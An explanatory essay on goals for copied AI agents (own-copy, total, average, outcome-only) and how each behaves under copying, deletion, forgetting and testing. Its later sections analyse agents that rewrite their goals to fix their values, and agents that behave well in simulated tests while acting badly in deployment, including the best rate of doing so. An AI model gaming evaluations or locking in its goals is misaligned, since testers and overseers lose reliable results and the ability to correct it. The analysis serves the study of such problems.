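An early version of anthropic decision theory, by Armstrong (2011), led Dai to ask how anyone could design a selfish agent to begin with. *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three designs:

- an agent whose goal depends only on its perceptions, as AIXI's does;
- an agent with an unchanging goal about the world, which includes a detailed description of the agent itself;
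- an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

In the two-room case, an agent whose concern narrows with each observation cares about both copies at first, but stops caring about the copy in Room 2 once it reads "Room 1". It can foresee this change and has a reason to prevent it. An agent that cares only about its own perceptions has the same reason if it gives both successors some weight beforehand. Dai notes that neither design is consistent on reflection, since both kinds of agent refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging case.

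In the example with the 1 and 2 units, the agent about to be copied expects ½ a unit if it keeps its goal and 1 unit if it makes both successors generous. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as ½ a unit for the rewrite. It has to make the change before the copying, while a single edit still reaches both successors. A copy that edited only itself afterwards would give up the 1 unit if it turned out to be the chooser, and its edit wouldn't make the other copy more generous.

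What it writes depends on how it weighted its successors. With equal weights, the new goal is to maximise

½*H*₁ + ½*H*₂,

where *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the registers of two named machines. The names matter because "my register" works like a file offset, to borrow a comparison from the discussion under Dai's post: the same stored number picks out different data on another computer. If the agent follows the original machine instead, it will write "maximise *H*₁" in both memories. The new machine will then work for a register that belongs to somebody else and put no value on its own.

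The goal with equal weights is similar to the average objective, but the two differ when a copy is deleted or copied again. Suppose again that the two copies have 10 and 2 points and that deletion counts as 0. If someone deletes the second copy, the mean rises from 6 to 10, but the weighted sum falls from 6 to 5. An agent that might become the second copy has no reason to approve the deletion in advance. Now suppose that an operator instead copies machine 2 again. An agent that splits its weight evenly at every step gives machine 1 a weight of ½ and the other two machines ¼ each, by the same multiplication that left Joe with such a small chance of remaining the original. The average gives each machine ⅓.

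Rewriting its goal preserves the concern an agent has at the time but doesn't restore any it has already lost. Dai points out that an AI whose values had narrowed would make its present values permanent. A copy that had already read "Room 1" would write down a goal that mentioned only machine 1. A human in the same position might decide the narrowing was a mistake and try to return to earlier values, but going back to before the first observation would mean no longer being selfish at all. Dai doesn't choose between these options and concludes that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

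An own-copy goal may not last, which is a practical problem for the designer. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that giving an AI system safe properties at the start isn't enough, because the system might have a motive to modify or remove them. Properties that persist are said to "tile". An agent with an own-copy goal has a motive to modify that goal if it expects to be copied. If the designer knows that copying is likely, it is safer to choose the weights in advance than to let the agent choose them.

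### Goals that mention no copy

A designer could leave the copies out of the goal. Suppose the goal assigns 10 points if a particular runway is clear of snow by six o'clock. Copying doesn't change this goal, so every copy has the same goal as the original, and none gains by obstructing another.

The agent may still copy itself, but only to get the work done. If one machine has a 0.7 chance of clearing the runway, a second with an independent chance raises this to 0.91, which is worth 2.1 points. A third raises it to 0.973, which is worth only another 0.63. If each extra machine uses resources worth 1 point, the agent makes one copy and stops. If each uses resources worth only 0.01 points, the agent would use six machines. If the failures come from a bug in the program, all the machines fail together and the agent has no reason to make any copies.

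Such a goal is harder to build than one about a register. A program can read H directly, but it has to infer the state of the runway from its sensors, and its goal must be about the runway itself, not its belief about the runway. One participant in the discussion under Dai's post drew the same distinction about the ducks in a pond near his childhood home, which he couldn't see. He cared how many ducks there were, and didn't want to maximise the number he *believed* were there, since he could do that with drugs. The designer also has to specify what counts as clear, and every copy will act on any mistake in that specification.

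The copies also become expendable. An agent that cares only about the runway will wreck one of its machines for a 0.001 increase in the chance of success, if it has no further use for the machine. That is acceptable if the machines are just equipment. If harm to them matters for its own sake, the designer has to include a penalty for it in the goal and decide whether to add up the harm across copies or average it.

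Another drawback is that a goal about one fixed outcome can't make different copies serve different people. If a delivery program's goal is to get Ann's parcels to her, a copy installed for Ben will also deliver Ann's parcels. The designer can avoid this with a goal that refers to a different person in each copy, such as "Deliver the parcels of this machine's owner." The copy on Ann's machine will then deliver her parcels, and the copy on Ben's will deliver his.

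### Deciding where one agent ends

Conitzer argues that designers have to settle questions of this kind because they can't take an AI system's identity, preferences and beliefs as given. A manufacturer may update all its self-driving cars together, using data recorded by some of them, which makes it awkward to regard each car as a separate agent. But an owner may still expect their own car to put their safety first and keep their location private. Conitzer cites an argument by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that few people would buy a car that didn't put its occupants first. Cars that did might therefore save more lives overall, because more people would switch to a safer technology.

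This is a serious argument for letting copies have different goals, though it depends on what customers will buy. It doesn't support the own-copy objective itself, since a car can have the goal of protecting its passengers without having a goal about its own register. The boundaries can also differ by function. Conitzer suggests that cars could decide selfishly while sharing all their data, or altruistically while sharing very little.

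When several people have a stake in the system, someone has to set the weights between them. Conitzer treats this as a voting problem and suggests asking each person for relative judgements. The method of combining the votes has to produce consistent ratios. If one point for car A's passengers is worth *x* points for car B's, and one point for car B's passengers is worth *y* points for car C's, then one point for car A's passengers should be worth *xy* points for car C's. The total objective is the special case where every ratio is 1. Conitzer acknowledges that the approach assumes that benefits add up, which some ethical theories deny.

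Conitzer considers dropping credences and comparing policies directly. But in complicated environments, forming beliefs first and then using them to choose can help greatly, so a designer may want to keep credences for convenience.

*The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around a single running instance, the underlying model or a persona. If so, an instruction to "look after yourself" would be close to the own-copy objective for a system that identified with one instance, but would cover every instance for a system that identified with the model.

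### Forgetting on purpose

Changing what copies know can have much the same effect as changing their goal. In the torture button case, an own-copy robot that hadn't read its label still agreed with the plan made before copying. The earlier program could therefore protect such a plan by having its successors leave their labels unread until they had chosen, but until then they couldn't do any work that depended on knowing where they were.

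Designers may have other reasons to build an agent that forgets. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that takes over when the human driver makes a major error. It needs to estimate how good the driver is but isn't allowed to store information about them. Conitzer adds that if a system erases its memory each time it starts to represent a new user, we may think of it as a series of different agents.

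*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes using forgetting as a commitment in dealings with others. It imagines a pill that erases chosen memories but leaves the user aware of having taken it. In the formal model, a player can take the pill once during a game, and the other players see them take it. Afterwards, the player can no longer tell apart some situations that they could have told apart before, and can't recover the lost information later. The payoffs stay the same, so any benefit comes from how the memory loss changes what the players do.

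The main example is Arrow's information paradox, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow. A spy wants to sell a list of names. The buyer won't pay without checking the list, but has no reason to pay after reading it. Suppose the list is worth 10 to the buyer and the price is 6. A buyer who remembers the list gets 10 by refusing to pay and 4 by paying. If refusing means forgetting the list, the buyer gets 0 by refusing and 4 by paying, so the sale goes ahead.

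A program could defeat this arrangement by saving a copy of itself before forgetting. If the two versions shared a goal, the saved one would have a reason to pass the list on. Because software could keep hidden copies, Schlegel and Sun rely on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that outsiders can check to confirm which code is running. These can enforce deletion, but they aren't completely secure. For example, researchers have extracted protected information from them by measuring memory access times.

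### A test the agent can't recognise

A tester may run a copy of an agent in a simulation before deciding whether to use it. The result is informative only if the agent can't tell the simulation from real use. In Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal, the software detected when a car was being tested. The agent must also forget any earlier tests, since remembering them could help it work out whether it is in a simulation.

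Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, turn this into a decision problem. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between an act that is good for the tester's aims and one that is bad for them. Once deployed, the agent gets 1 point for the good act and 10 for the bad one. The tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5, and runs at most two. If the agent acts badly in a simulation, the tester doesn't deploy it and it gets 0.

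Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts well, and suppose the tester decides afresh before each simulation. The agent reaches real use with probability

1/5 + (4/5)*p* × 1/5 + ((4/5)*p*)² = (5 + 4*p* + 16*p*²)/25,

and is then worth 10 − 9*p* on average. Its expected score is the product of the two:

(10 − 9*p*)(5 + 4*p* + 16*p*²)/25.

The score peaks at 2.43, when *p* is about 0.55. Always acting badly scores 2, and always acting well scores 1. Always acting badly is also a stable policy for a causal reasoner, because a small increase in *p* from zero lowers the score. A program that searched for a better policy by small steps would get stuck at *p* = 0 if it started with *p* below about 0.02.

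The researchers describe two purposes of such tests, to screen out agents that act badly and to discipline them into acting well. In this example, the discipline is of limited use. The agent that always acts badly reaches real use in 20% of runs and does harm each time. The agent with the best policy acts well more often than not, but reaches real use in 48% of runs and does harm in about 22% of all runs. More testing helps. If the tester always runs *n* simulations, the agent's best policy is to act well with probability 10*n*/(9(*n* + 1)), up to a maximum of 1, which gives 0.56 for one simulation, 0.74 for two, and 1 for nine or more.

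These figures assume that the agent counts points from the whole run, so a simulated copy behaves well to benefit a later copy. An agent with a strict own-copy objective has no reason to do this. If it is in a simulation, it gains nothing either way, and if it isn't, acting badly earns it 10 points instead of 1. It therefore always acts badly, and the tester catches it in four runs out of five. An agent with the average objective also does best by always acting badly if each simulated copy counts as a score of 0, because passing more tests adds more zeros to the average.

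Larger versions include several kinds of situation and more than one round of real use, so an agent might behave well in one situation in order to behave badly in another later. Tewolde and colleagues tested eight computational methods for solving such problems on a set of 61. The set also included random problems and a search in which the agent must forget each unsuitable candidate it examines.

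A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy finished on only 28% of the problems. In simulated tests, it could handle decision trees with only up to about 100,000 positions. The other methods search for stable policies, and a family of them called regret matching did particularly well. For each act, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that act would have done than the current policy, then chooses acts in proportion to the positive totals. On a simulated test with about 13,000 positions, one version took a second to match the value that the commercial solver found in over four minutes. On a test with four million positions, it reached the same value as ordinary gradient descent in 7 minutes instead of 45.

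A tester could use these methods to predict how an agent with known payoffs would respond to a testing scheme. However, the experiments didn't test any real AI system, and a real tester may not know the agent's payoffs. The methods are fast but don't always find a good policy. The researchers constructed a problem in which both gradient descent and regret matching settle on a policy far worse than the best one.

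### The objectives compared

In the table, the total and average objectives count all descendants of a fixed ancestor, and simulated copies score 0. The last column is for a goal that specifies only an outcome in the world.

| Contingency | Own-copy | Total | Average | Outcome only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy can take 1 point or give the other copy 2 | Plans to give, then takes | Gives | Gives | Does whatever helps the outcome |
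| The agent has 10 points and can copy itself for *c* | Refuses | Copies if *c* is below 5 | Refuses | Copies if the extra help is worth more than *c* |
| Someone can delete the worse off of two copies, with 10 and 2 points | The better-off copy doesn't mind, and the other objects | Both object | Both approve | Both approve if it helps the outcome |
| Someone can delete the worse off of two copies, with 10 and −4 points | The better-off copy doesn't mind, and the other prefers a score of 0 | Both approve | Both approve | Both approve if it helps the outcome |
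| Two copies want one job and can jam each other | Both jam, unless they treat their choices as linked | Neither jams | Neither jams | Neither jams if one machine can do the job |
| The agent expects copying and can edit its goal | Writes fixed weights for its successors | Leaves the goal alone | Leaves the goal alone | Leaves the goal alone |
| The agent prefers the bad act and may be in a simulated test | Always acts badly | Acts well about 55% of the time | Always acts badly | Acts well about 55% of the time if only real use matters |
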